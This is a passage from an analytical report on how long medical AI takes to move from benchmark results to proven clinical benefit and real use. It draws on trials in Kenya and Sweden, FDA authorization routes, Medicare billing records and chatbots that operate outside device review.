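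### Where the accuracy went

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these results in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* to explain the drop in accuracy. They call the drop the evaluation–deployment gap and measure it in percentage points, not time. "Deployment" is a loose word for a study without patients.

They start from the idea that every benchmark contains assumptions about how people will use the model. If R_B is performance on the benchmark and R_D is performance in use, then

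R_D − R_B ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + …

where each Γ is the change in the score when one assumption no longer holds. To estimate the changes, they dropped the assumptions one at a time:

| What the score measures | Relevant condition named | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Model alone, with a single message in a user's own words | 83% | −12 points |
| Model after a back-and-forth conversation with a user | 64% | −19 points |
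| The user's own final answer | 34% | −30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions. These account for 31 points (12 + 19) of the 61-point drop, and a better benchmark could measure this part of the loss by using messages and conversations from real users. The last step accounts for the other 30 points and depends on outcome assumptions, such as that users will accept a correct answer. Only a study of what people do can test those.

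The even split is imprecise. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything the first two steps failed to capture. The 12 and the 19 would change if the researchers dropped the assumptions in the other order, though their sum would not. Bean and colleagues' own count gives a somewhat different split. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations, which would put about 26 points of the loss before the user's final choice and 34 after it. Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers from this one trial may not apply elsewhere.

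On any of these splits, none of the 61 points comes from waiting for approval or access. The participants already had the models, so faster approval or cheaper access would only have given more people a tool that didn't help. The split does affect how long a solution might take. Developers can collect real users' messages and retest a model fairly quickly, but finding out whether people act on its advice takes a new study.

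Professionals can have the same difficulty. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses after seeing a model's advice and preferred the notes it helped write, but they got no better at giving the tests to the patients who needed them.

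### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see most patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the electronic record while the officer fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer makes every decision.

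*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. About half of the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, had the AI tool. Physicians who didn't know which visits involved AI reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

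To get these results, Penda had to do more than install the tool. An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but in its first month the clinicians who could see its red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The effect grew after that. About 13 months passed between the first version's introduction and the start of this coaching in March 2025, even though the institution was willing and the model was capable. This part of the gap is the time people took to find a way of working with the tool.

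*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without an almost identical tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

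Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't show a clear effect.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect whether AI halved the rate of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI, there was little room for improvement, and many of the errors the tool prevents probably never show up in this outcome. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

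The trial also shows how much the tool's effect depends on the clinicians who receive its advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. The researchers offered no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see its effect under ordinary conditions. More coaching might have produced a larger effect, but a hospital that buys such a tool may not provide coaching either.

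### Breast screening in Sweden

AI's ability seems to have carried over much better in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, a program that gives each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) a risk score from 1 to 10. More than 100,000 women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists in the AI group read the images.

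*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final analysis, published in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some that radiologists missed.

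HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial met its aim of showing noninferiority, meaning that reading with AI support was not meaningfully worse than standard reading. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the 12% difference could be chance. Sensitivity was 73.8% in the control group and 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

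Outcomes this rare require very large trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, explains that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and that even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

It probably helped that the program received the same kind of input in the clinic as in earlier tests. Its scores did not depend on how well a patient described her symptoms, and the specialists who used them could judge the images for themselves. In Raman and colleagues' terms, the task and outcome assumptions were both closer to the truth than they were for the chatbots.

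Images can still differ between hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in the NHS. On 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up, the system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to readjust the score at which the system flags a mammogram, so hospitals relying on it from the first day would have used the wrong setting.

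### Conversations before an appointment

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In text conversations with actors playing patients, it diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have since tried it with real patients. Google Research describes a single-center study in which AMIE gathered information from patients before a new primary care appointment and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor.

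The study had no comparison group, so it could show whether such conversations are feasible and whether obvious safety problems arise, but not whether the conversations improve patients' diagnoses. Tundra Space's *A Prospective Cohort Study of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer's Ability*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists 100 participants, a start date of 2 April 2025 and a completion date of 6 April 2026. This small feasibility study, which followed tests with actors, therefore took a year in the clinic, and a randomized trial would have to come after it.

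Studies without patients can produce much more dramatic results in much less time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually difficult, and the physicians were generalists who could not search the internet or consult a colleague. The comparison is good evidence that the system can solve hard written cases, but not that it would beat a working doctor who has those resources and can question the patient.

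### A sepsis alarm that came before the evidence

Epic, a US company that sells medical record software, made the sepsis predictor that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for its misleadingly good internal tests. The predictor was supposed to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals started using it before there was independent evidence of how well it worked. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) recounts that when Wong and colleagues evaluated it at an outside hospital in 2021, it detected only 33% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

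Suppose that 70 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis. The predictor would raise alerts for 180 patients, but only 23 of them would have sepsis, so nearly seven in eight alerts would be false. It would also miss the other 47 patients with sepsis.

One of the predictor's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, a standard treatment for sepsis. In past records, such an order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well, because it often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The predictor therefore had part of the answer when it was tested. On the ward, an alarm that goes off after the doctor has started treatment is too late to be useful.

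The capability that Epic's internal tests seemed to show was largely an illusion. Measuring the deployment gap from those tests to wide use would make this case look like a fast success, but a longer gap that included an outside test would have been better for patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases of systems that did well on benchmarks and then disappointed in practice. They were looking for such cases, so the collection shows that the problem occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

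### How old the evidence is when it appears

The dates of these studies give a direct measure of how long rigorous evidence takes:

| Study | Participants or visits | Publication | From first participant | From last participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | 16 months |
| Korom and colleagues | January to April 2025 | July 2025 | about 6 months | about 3 months |
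| Agweyu and colleagues | April to July 2025 | June 2026 | 14 months | 11 months |
| MASAI, final results | April 2021 to December 2022 | January 2026 | 4 years 9 months | 3 years 1 month |

Korom and colleagues were fastest partly because they posted their results as a preprint instead of waiting for peer review. MASAI was slowest because interval cancers take time to appear, and better AI or faster publishing could not shorten that time.

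The chatbot and AI Consult trials published in 2026 both tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. A hospital that insisted on a published randomized trial of GPT-4o would have waited 21 months after the model's release for Bean and colleagues' results, or 25 months for Agweyu and colleagues'. By then OpenAI had released much newer models.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records on language models in medicine, only 84 of which were randomized trials. Among records that named a model, the median age of the model at publication was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints. Of the randomized trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

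Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the delay to the choice of model rather than the length of trials. They found that, among studies of model families still in development, randomized trials were no further behind than other studies. This comparison includes only 22 trials. It may also hide some of the delay, because a study can count as current if its model family is still getting updates, even if the researchers tested an early version.

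The two GPT-4o trials suggest that the time taken to run and publish a trial also matters. Bean and colleagues enrolled their first participant about three months after the model's release and published 18 months later. Agweyu and colleagues started 11 months after release and published 14 months later. In both cases, the model was less than half as old when the trial began as it was at publication.

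Faster peer review would only partly solve the problem of studies evaluating superseded models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of those published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Among journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after it.

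A model's age doesn't show how much less capable it is than the newest ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) tried to measure that gap for 18,574 published evaluations in medicine, law, coding and other fields, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart. The gap grew by about four points a year.

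The median shortfall of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when the researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52. The typical shortfall may therefore be much smaller than 10.45 points, although researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to choose recent models.

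Readers can easily miss the problem, because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some kind of diagnosis may be reading about a cheap model from two years earlier. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations, so their audit doesn't show that newer models would have done better. Bean and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution, because their models were already right about 95% of the time on their own, and a more capable model could add at most about five points.

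### Evidence from legal work

Trials with lawyers tell us less about high-stakes use. In the randomized experiments, researchers have mostly given law students invented assignments and measured the speed and quality of their work. This can show whether a chatbot helps someone write a better memo, but not whether a judge would accept the argument or a client would be better off. Those last two are the outcome assumptions in a legal setting. Raman and colleagues think their approach would suit law, because legal decisions also involve real people and a test can't fully reproduce them.

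Reporting is also poor. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether 84 legal papers disclosed the settings that affect a model's performance, such as whether it could use tools. None disclosed all the settings that applied. The legal cases in Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection include fluent documents with citations that weren't valid authority. A grader who judged such a document on its writing might give it a high mark, even though filing it could harm the client.

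### One version in one workflow

A trial tests one version of a system, used in one way, and both can change soon afterward. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, version 2.1 would send more of the detectable cancers to a second radiologist. It is probably at least as good as version 1.7, but the trial can't confirm that.

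Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can switch to newer models as they appear. AI Consult would allow this, because it can run on any general-purpose model. But a newer model isn't always better for a clinic. Penda chose quick responses over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice is useless once the patient has left the room. A replacement might also need different instructions. Penda had to carefully adjust how serious a problem must be to trigger a red warning, because clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

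Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool among 4,693 patients. By the 3/n rule, such harm probably affects fewer than about one patient in 1,600. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so the result is still compatible with a serious harm every day or two.

Gradual effects on people's skills are also hard to detect. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study of colonoscopy, an examination that looks for growths that could become cancerous. Experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterward. Critics point out that the study included 19 doctors and that the two groups of patients differed, so the decline may not be real. If it is real, a trial that began after the decline would overstate the benefit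 of AI, because the doctors working without it would be worse than they used to be.

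## Approval and billing records in medicine

Most medical AI reaches patients without a trial like the ones in Sweden and Kenya. In the United States, a company that wants to sell diagnostic software generally needs authorization from the FDA, and a clinic that buys it often needs an insurer to pay for its use. Both steps leave dated public records, even for products that hardly anyone uses. These records are good evidence of when a company could sell a product and how often doctors billed for it, but not of whether it helped patients. They also leave out software that needs neither authorization nor a billing code.

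### Authorization by similarity

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorizations of AI devices from 1995 to the end of 2025. The FDA issued about two a year until 2015 and 331 in 2025. An updated product that goes through review again counts as a new authorization, so there are fewer products than authorizations. Most authorizations are for radiology devices, though their share fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

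About 96% of the authorizations came through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer names a product already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no new kind of safety question. The manufacturer normally submits test results, such as accuracy on stored scans, but doesn't have to run a trial showing that patients benefit. A device with no predicate can go through the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

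Once the FDA clears a device through 510(k), it can serve as the predicate for another. If device B resembles its predicate A, and device C resembles its predicate B, C may still have little in common with A, even if A is the only one tested on patients. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, note that the predicates of AI devices often contain no AI and that the FDA approved them for different tasks.

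There is a reasonable case for the 510(k) route, since a company that improves software for measuring the heart shouldn't have to prove again that measuring the heart is useful. But the route makes the number of authorizations a poor guide to how much medical AI has been shown to help. The rise to 331 a year means that many more products get through this stage, though it doesn't show whether each one gets through sooner after its developer first shows that it works.

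### The wait for Medicare coverage

Insurers can take years to cover a technology after regulators authorize it. Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023), in *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare*, followed 281 technologies that the FDA authorized between 2016 and 2019. Medicare didn't pay directly for 110 of them, such as surgical supplies, and another 107 fitted existing billing codes and coverage rules. The remaining 64 needed new coverage, and 28 of them had it by the end of 2022.

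The median wait for coverage was 5.7 years from FDA authorization. This is the estimated time by which half of all 64 technologies would be covered, not the median wait among the 28 that were. The estimate accounts for censoring. For example, a device authorized in December 2019 had been waiting for only three years when the study ended, so it counts as uncovered for those three years and then drops out of the calculation. The estimate is imprecise because its 90% confidence interval starts at 4.4 years and Sexton and colleagues had too few covered technologies to calculate an upper limit. They also defined coverage generously, so a new billing code could count as coverage without any formal decision by Medicare.

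Within five years, 67.9% of the technologies from large manufacturers had coverage, compared with 19.4% of those from companies with fewer than 200 employees. Sexton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in coverage between technologies with the strongest grade of clinical evidence and the rest, although the five-year figures were 48.7% and 28.0%. With only 64 technologies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for better evidence. Still, the results suggest that knowing how to get through the coverage process matters a lot.

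The 5.7 years is not an estimate for AI. The 64 technologies included laboratory tests and treatments of many kinds. Sexton and colleagues excluded software that had no Medicare benefit category, as well as 510(k) devices that the FDA had not named breakthrough devices, although nearly all AI devices use the 510(k) route. Many AI tools never face this wait, because a hospital may bill for a scan as usual and use its own budget to pay for the software that reads it. The hospital then needs no new coverage, but it earns nothing extra from the software.

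The figure is more relevant to products that depend on a new kind of payment, such as IDx-DR. IDx-DR's dedicated billing code would count as coverage under the study's definition. It arrived after about two years and nine months, sooner than coverage did for at least 70% of the 64 technologies.

The US government has considered removing this wait. In January 2021, Medicare's administrators published a rule that would have given breakthrough devices up to four years of national coverage as soon as the FDA authorized them. According to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*, they repealed it before it took effect, because they lacked information about Medicare patients and there might be unknown risks. At least part of the wait is therefore deliberate.

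### What doctors have billed for

The insurance claims that Wu and colleagues used to count AI eye examinations also cover 15 other AI procedures. Together, the 16 procedures account for about 91,500 of the 16 billion claims in the database from January 2015 to June 2023, or roughly six per million. The eye examination and a test for coronary artery disease make up 90% of these AI claims. The coronary test, with 67,306 claims, uses software such as HeartFlow's to model the heart's arteries from a scan and estimate how well blood flows through them. Only four of the 16 procedures had more than 1,000 claims, and d-Nav, a tool for setting insulin doses, had one.

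It was too early to call most of these products failures, because half of the procedures had billing codes that were only about a year old or newer. d-Nav's was five months old. Price may also explain some of the concentration. Medicare's national rate in 2021 was $930.34 for the heart test in an office setting and $45.36 for the eye examination, so a company selling the heart test could afford to spend much more on persuading each hospital to use it.

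The claims also miss a lot of use. Wu and colleagues could not count software that hospitals use without billing for it, or a stroke detection product that Medicare pays for through a separate hospital scheme. They also could not count modern AI for mammograms, because it shares a billing code with software from the 1990s.

Medicare's records for later years show fast growth from a very low base. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the US professional services firm Manatt, found that claims for AI-enabled care rose 38-fold, from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023. Some of this growth reflects changes in what could be counted, because in 2018 only the heart test had AI billing codes and other AI care did not appear in the claims.

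Another large part comes from software that looks for signs of heart dysfunction in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its billing code took effect in January 2023 and covered almost 40,000 people that year, more than a third of the 104,769 Medicare patients who received any AI-enabled care. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains the high number. Minnesota, where Mayo is based, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million Medicare patients, while Vermont had 136. If the trial explains the high number, many of these claims reflect research rather than ordinary clinics choosing to use the product. Even with these claims included, only about one Medicare patient in 600 received AI-enabled care in 2023.

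A claim is also only a request for payment. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of 83,392 AI services that radiologists billed to traditional Medicare between 2018 and 2023. Medicare paid for 47.4% of them, and the heart test made up 90.7% of those it paid for. It paid for 31.8% of the services in 2023, down from about three-quarters over the previous five years, a figure implied by the study's totals. The data don't include the reasons for refusal. Most of the services in the study date from 2023, so radiologists' use of AI was growing much faster than Medicare's willingness to pay for it.

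### Evidence behind the authorizations

Evidence about patients has not kept pace with the growth in authorizations. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls patients and then follows what happens to them. (Their table classes four of the 34 as retrospective, so the true number may be 30.) Twelve of the 34 had published results in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three had outcomes such as death, serious illness or ability to function as their main measure. Most of the others measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

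The count probably misses some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched the FDA's summaries for trial registration numbers, but could not open some of the summaries in full. They also searched for publications that mentioned a device by name. Both searches could miss a trial that a hospital organized after authorization. The study also did not compare these devices with ones without AI, which often have little evidence too.

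Some of the other 1,354 devices may not have needed an outcome trial. Software that sharpens an image or outlines an organ may be useful without measurably changing how long people live, and the study didn't sort devices by risk or autonomy. Still, radiology had 1,059 devices and only three linked trials. Many of those devices flag possible disease, and whether that helps patients depends on what doctors do next.

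Recalls provide some evidence of how devices perform after they go on sale. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, an average of 1.2 years after approval. Both figures are probably too low, because many of the devices were still new and could be recalled later.

Reports of harm are rare. For the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, its database held 489 reports of problems, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Visible failures, such as software attaching a scan to the wrong patient, are the most likely to be reported. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumor, nobody may ever connect the delayed diagnosis to the software. Nobody has a reason to report a device that works as designed but doesn't help patients.

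### Computer-aided mammography

An earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection for mammograms, went from authorization to majority use in ten years at most. This use was high-stakes, since a missed cancer can kill. In 1998 the FDA approved the first such system, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. Early studies had suggested that such software could raise cancer detection by up to 20%. Medicare began paying extra for it in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

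The large studies came later. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 mammography centers, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more healthy women in every 1,000 were called back for further tests. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

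In 2015, 17 years after the first approval, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and did no better with it on any other measure.

Neither study randomly assigned women to be screened with or without the software, so some of the differences could come from the centers or the patients. But a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms. Wu and colleagues mention two explanations from other researchers for the disappointing results: radiologists used the software differently in practice than in the early studies, and clinics switched from film to digital images. False alarms probably contributed too, since fewer than one screened woman in 100 has cancer and nearly all of the software's marks were therefore wrong.

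This history shows that payment can bring a product into majority use well before anyone knows whether it works. It doesn't show that AI fails at mammography, since the newer program in the Swedish MASAI trial did much better.

### Language models under device review

Devices that use large language models have only just begun to appear in the FDA's records. Bergman and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that no approved device used one. On 23 December the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026 and, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, calls UpDoc the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model.

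The app gives the language model a narrow job. A clinician sets each patient's treatment plan, including the instructions for changing the dose. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, another law firm's newsletter, explains that a fixed algorithm does the dosing while the language model handles the conversation. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. This design limits the harm the language model can do, but the model could in principle still affect the dose by misunderstanding what a patient says about their blood sugar.

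UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, the insulin tool with a single claim in Wu and colleagues' database. A predicate has to be legally on the market, but it doesn't need a long record of use.

The FDA has cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays. Its maker derived it from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. Cognita's system comes closer to doing a radiologist's whole job by making an initial assessment of the X-ray for use in a report. In March 2026 it received the FDA's breakthrough designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*), which doesn't permit sale.

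The FDA is still working out how to judge such systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that suggests testing generative AI devices somewhat like trainee doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. It accepted comments until 19 October and received hundreds (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). A discussion paper comes before draft guidance, which usually comes before final guidance, so settled rules are probably some way off.

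The FDA is letting a few products reach patients before it authorizes them. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that selected companies can offer a device within a new Medicare payment program for chronic disease while the agency doesn't enforce certain rules, including the requirement to get FDA authorization first. Companies must collect data on how the device performs, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually. Devices that could pose a serious risk aren't eligible, and a clinician must supervise treatment. The FDA plans to accept about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care.

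In the pilot, a product can have paying customers before it has authorization, which reverses the usual order. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) named the first company in July and said that the agency had not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses.

The pilot had four participants by 21 August, two of them with generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Cadence Solutions' tool helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, and Limbic's voice agent delivers cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Limbic's selection is striking because the FDA had never authorized an AI device for mental health, as Steptoe points out. Selection only gives permission, and doesn't show how many patients use either product.

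### Software outside device review

Much of the AI that doctors and patients use today never went through device review. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software, including administrative software, from the US legal definition of a medical device. It also exempted some decision support software for health professionals, provided that the software doesn't analyze images and that professionals can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of this exemption, so exempt software can in some cases recommend a single option instead of a list.

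The exemption gives developers a reason to keep a clinician in charge, because software that acts alone is more likely to count as a device. But the exemption requires only that the clinician be able to check the software's reasoning. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged that most clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the AI's warnings were unjustified, so being able to check a recommendation doesn't guarantee that a clinician will judge it well.

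Decision support of this kind can spread widely without leaving a public record. Epic built its sepsis predictor on hospital data from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021, when Wong and colleagues published their outside evaluation. The predictor had no FDA decision or billing code that could be used to date its first use or measure its spread.

Note-taking assistants listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. An early product from the speech recognition company Nuance relied on people to finish the drafts. In March 2023, within a week of GPT-4's release, Nuance announced a version that used the model to write notes automatically. That October, the Permanente Medical Group in California introduced another supplier's assistant, and 3,442 of its doctors used it in the first ten weeks. Adoption was probably this fast largely because doctors are supposed to correct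 each draft before signing it and the software gives no medical advice.

Clinical reference chatbots answer doctors' questions from the medical literature. In December 2022, Google reported that its Med-PaLM model had scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, above the approximate pass mark of 60%. By July 2025, OpenEvidence, which offers doctors such a chatbot for free, was reporting that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily.

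Use of consumer health chatbots came before demonstrated capability. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, a month before Google's exam result, and people could ask it about their symptoms from the first day. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. Some of these conversations are plainly high-stakes. In October 2025 the company estimated that more than a million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A developer can keep its chatbot out of device review by saying it isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, but people can still use it for both.

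Utah has gone further in removing human checks. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without an error would mean that the true error rate is probably below 1.2%. That limit may be acceptable for minor errors, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous error in every few hundred renewals. The risk is smaller than in ordinary prescribing because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and the pilot excludes controlled painkillers.

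Doctronic's main published evidence was for urgent care rather than prescription renewal. In July 2025, researchers at the company reported that its AI's treatment plans were consistent with doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Renewing a prescription requires noticing changes since the last one, such as a new pregnancy or failing kidneys, and comparing treatment plans for new complaints doesn't directly test this.

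| Route | Capability | Use | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking assistant | GPT-4's release, March 2023 | Over 3,400 doctors in one medical group, December 2023 | 9 months |
| Reference chatbot | Med-PaLM's exam result, December 2022 | Reported daily use by over 40% of US physicians, July 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| Consumer chatbot | Med-PaLM's exam result, December 2022 | ChatGPT's public release, November 2022 | none |
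| Autonomous prescription renewal | Doctronic's comparison with doctors, July 2025 | Utah's pilot, January 2026 | 6 months |
| Authorized device with a language model | Med-PaLM's exam result, December 2022 | FDA clearance of UpDoc, December 2025 | 3 years |

The starting points are approximate, because GPT-4's release wasn't a test of note-taking and an exam doesn't test insulin coaching. The end points also differ. UpDoc's clearance only permits its sale, while the figure for reference chatbots is close to majority use.

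### Where the delay is getting shorter

FDA review took 89 days for IDx-DR in 2018 and 85 days for UpDoc in 2025, the two cases with exact dates, even though UpDoc used the less demanding route. Most of the time before authorization goes into building a product and collecting evidence. The first authorization for diabetic eye disease came 16 months after Google's 2016 paper, and the first for a device with a patient-facing language model came three years after Med-PaLM. Two cases can't establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that new kinds of AI are getting through device review sooner.

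Sexton and colleagues followed payment for technologies from 2016–2019, but there is no later group to compare them with. The gap before paid use has clearly shrunk for the few dozen companies that the FDA accepts into its pilot, because the new Medicare program removes the wait for them.

The fairest way to compare billed use is to look at each procedure in the first year of its code. The heart test reached at most 2,582 Medicare patients in 2018, and the electrocardiogram software reached almost 40,000 in 2023. This large increase may depend on one trial at one institution, and other codes from the same period had almost no use, so the claims don't show that products in general are spreading faster. No billed AI procedure in these records is close to majority use.

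Access has become much faster outside device review. Doctors and patients can use a new general-purpose model within days of its release, and note-taking assistants and reference chatbots have spread in a few years or less. Decision support built into hospital records is harder to judge, because hospitals don't have to report when they switch it on. For work without human checks, Utah's six months is the shortest delay here between a published test and authorized use, but it comes from one state pilot covering a limited list of drugs. A state can waive only its own rules, so companies that want to do the same nationwide may still have to meet FDA requirements.

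## Dated records of military deployment

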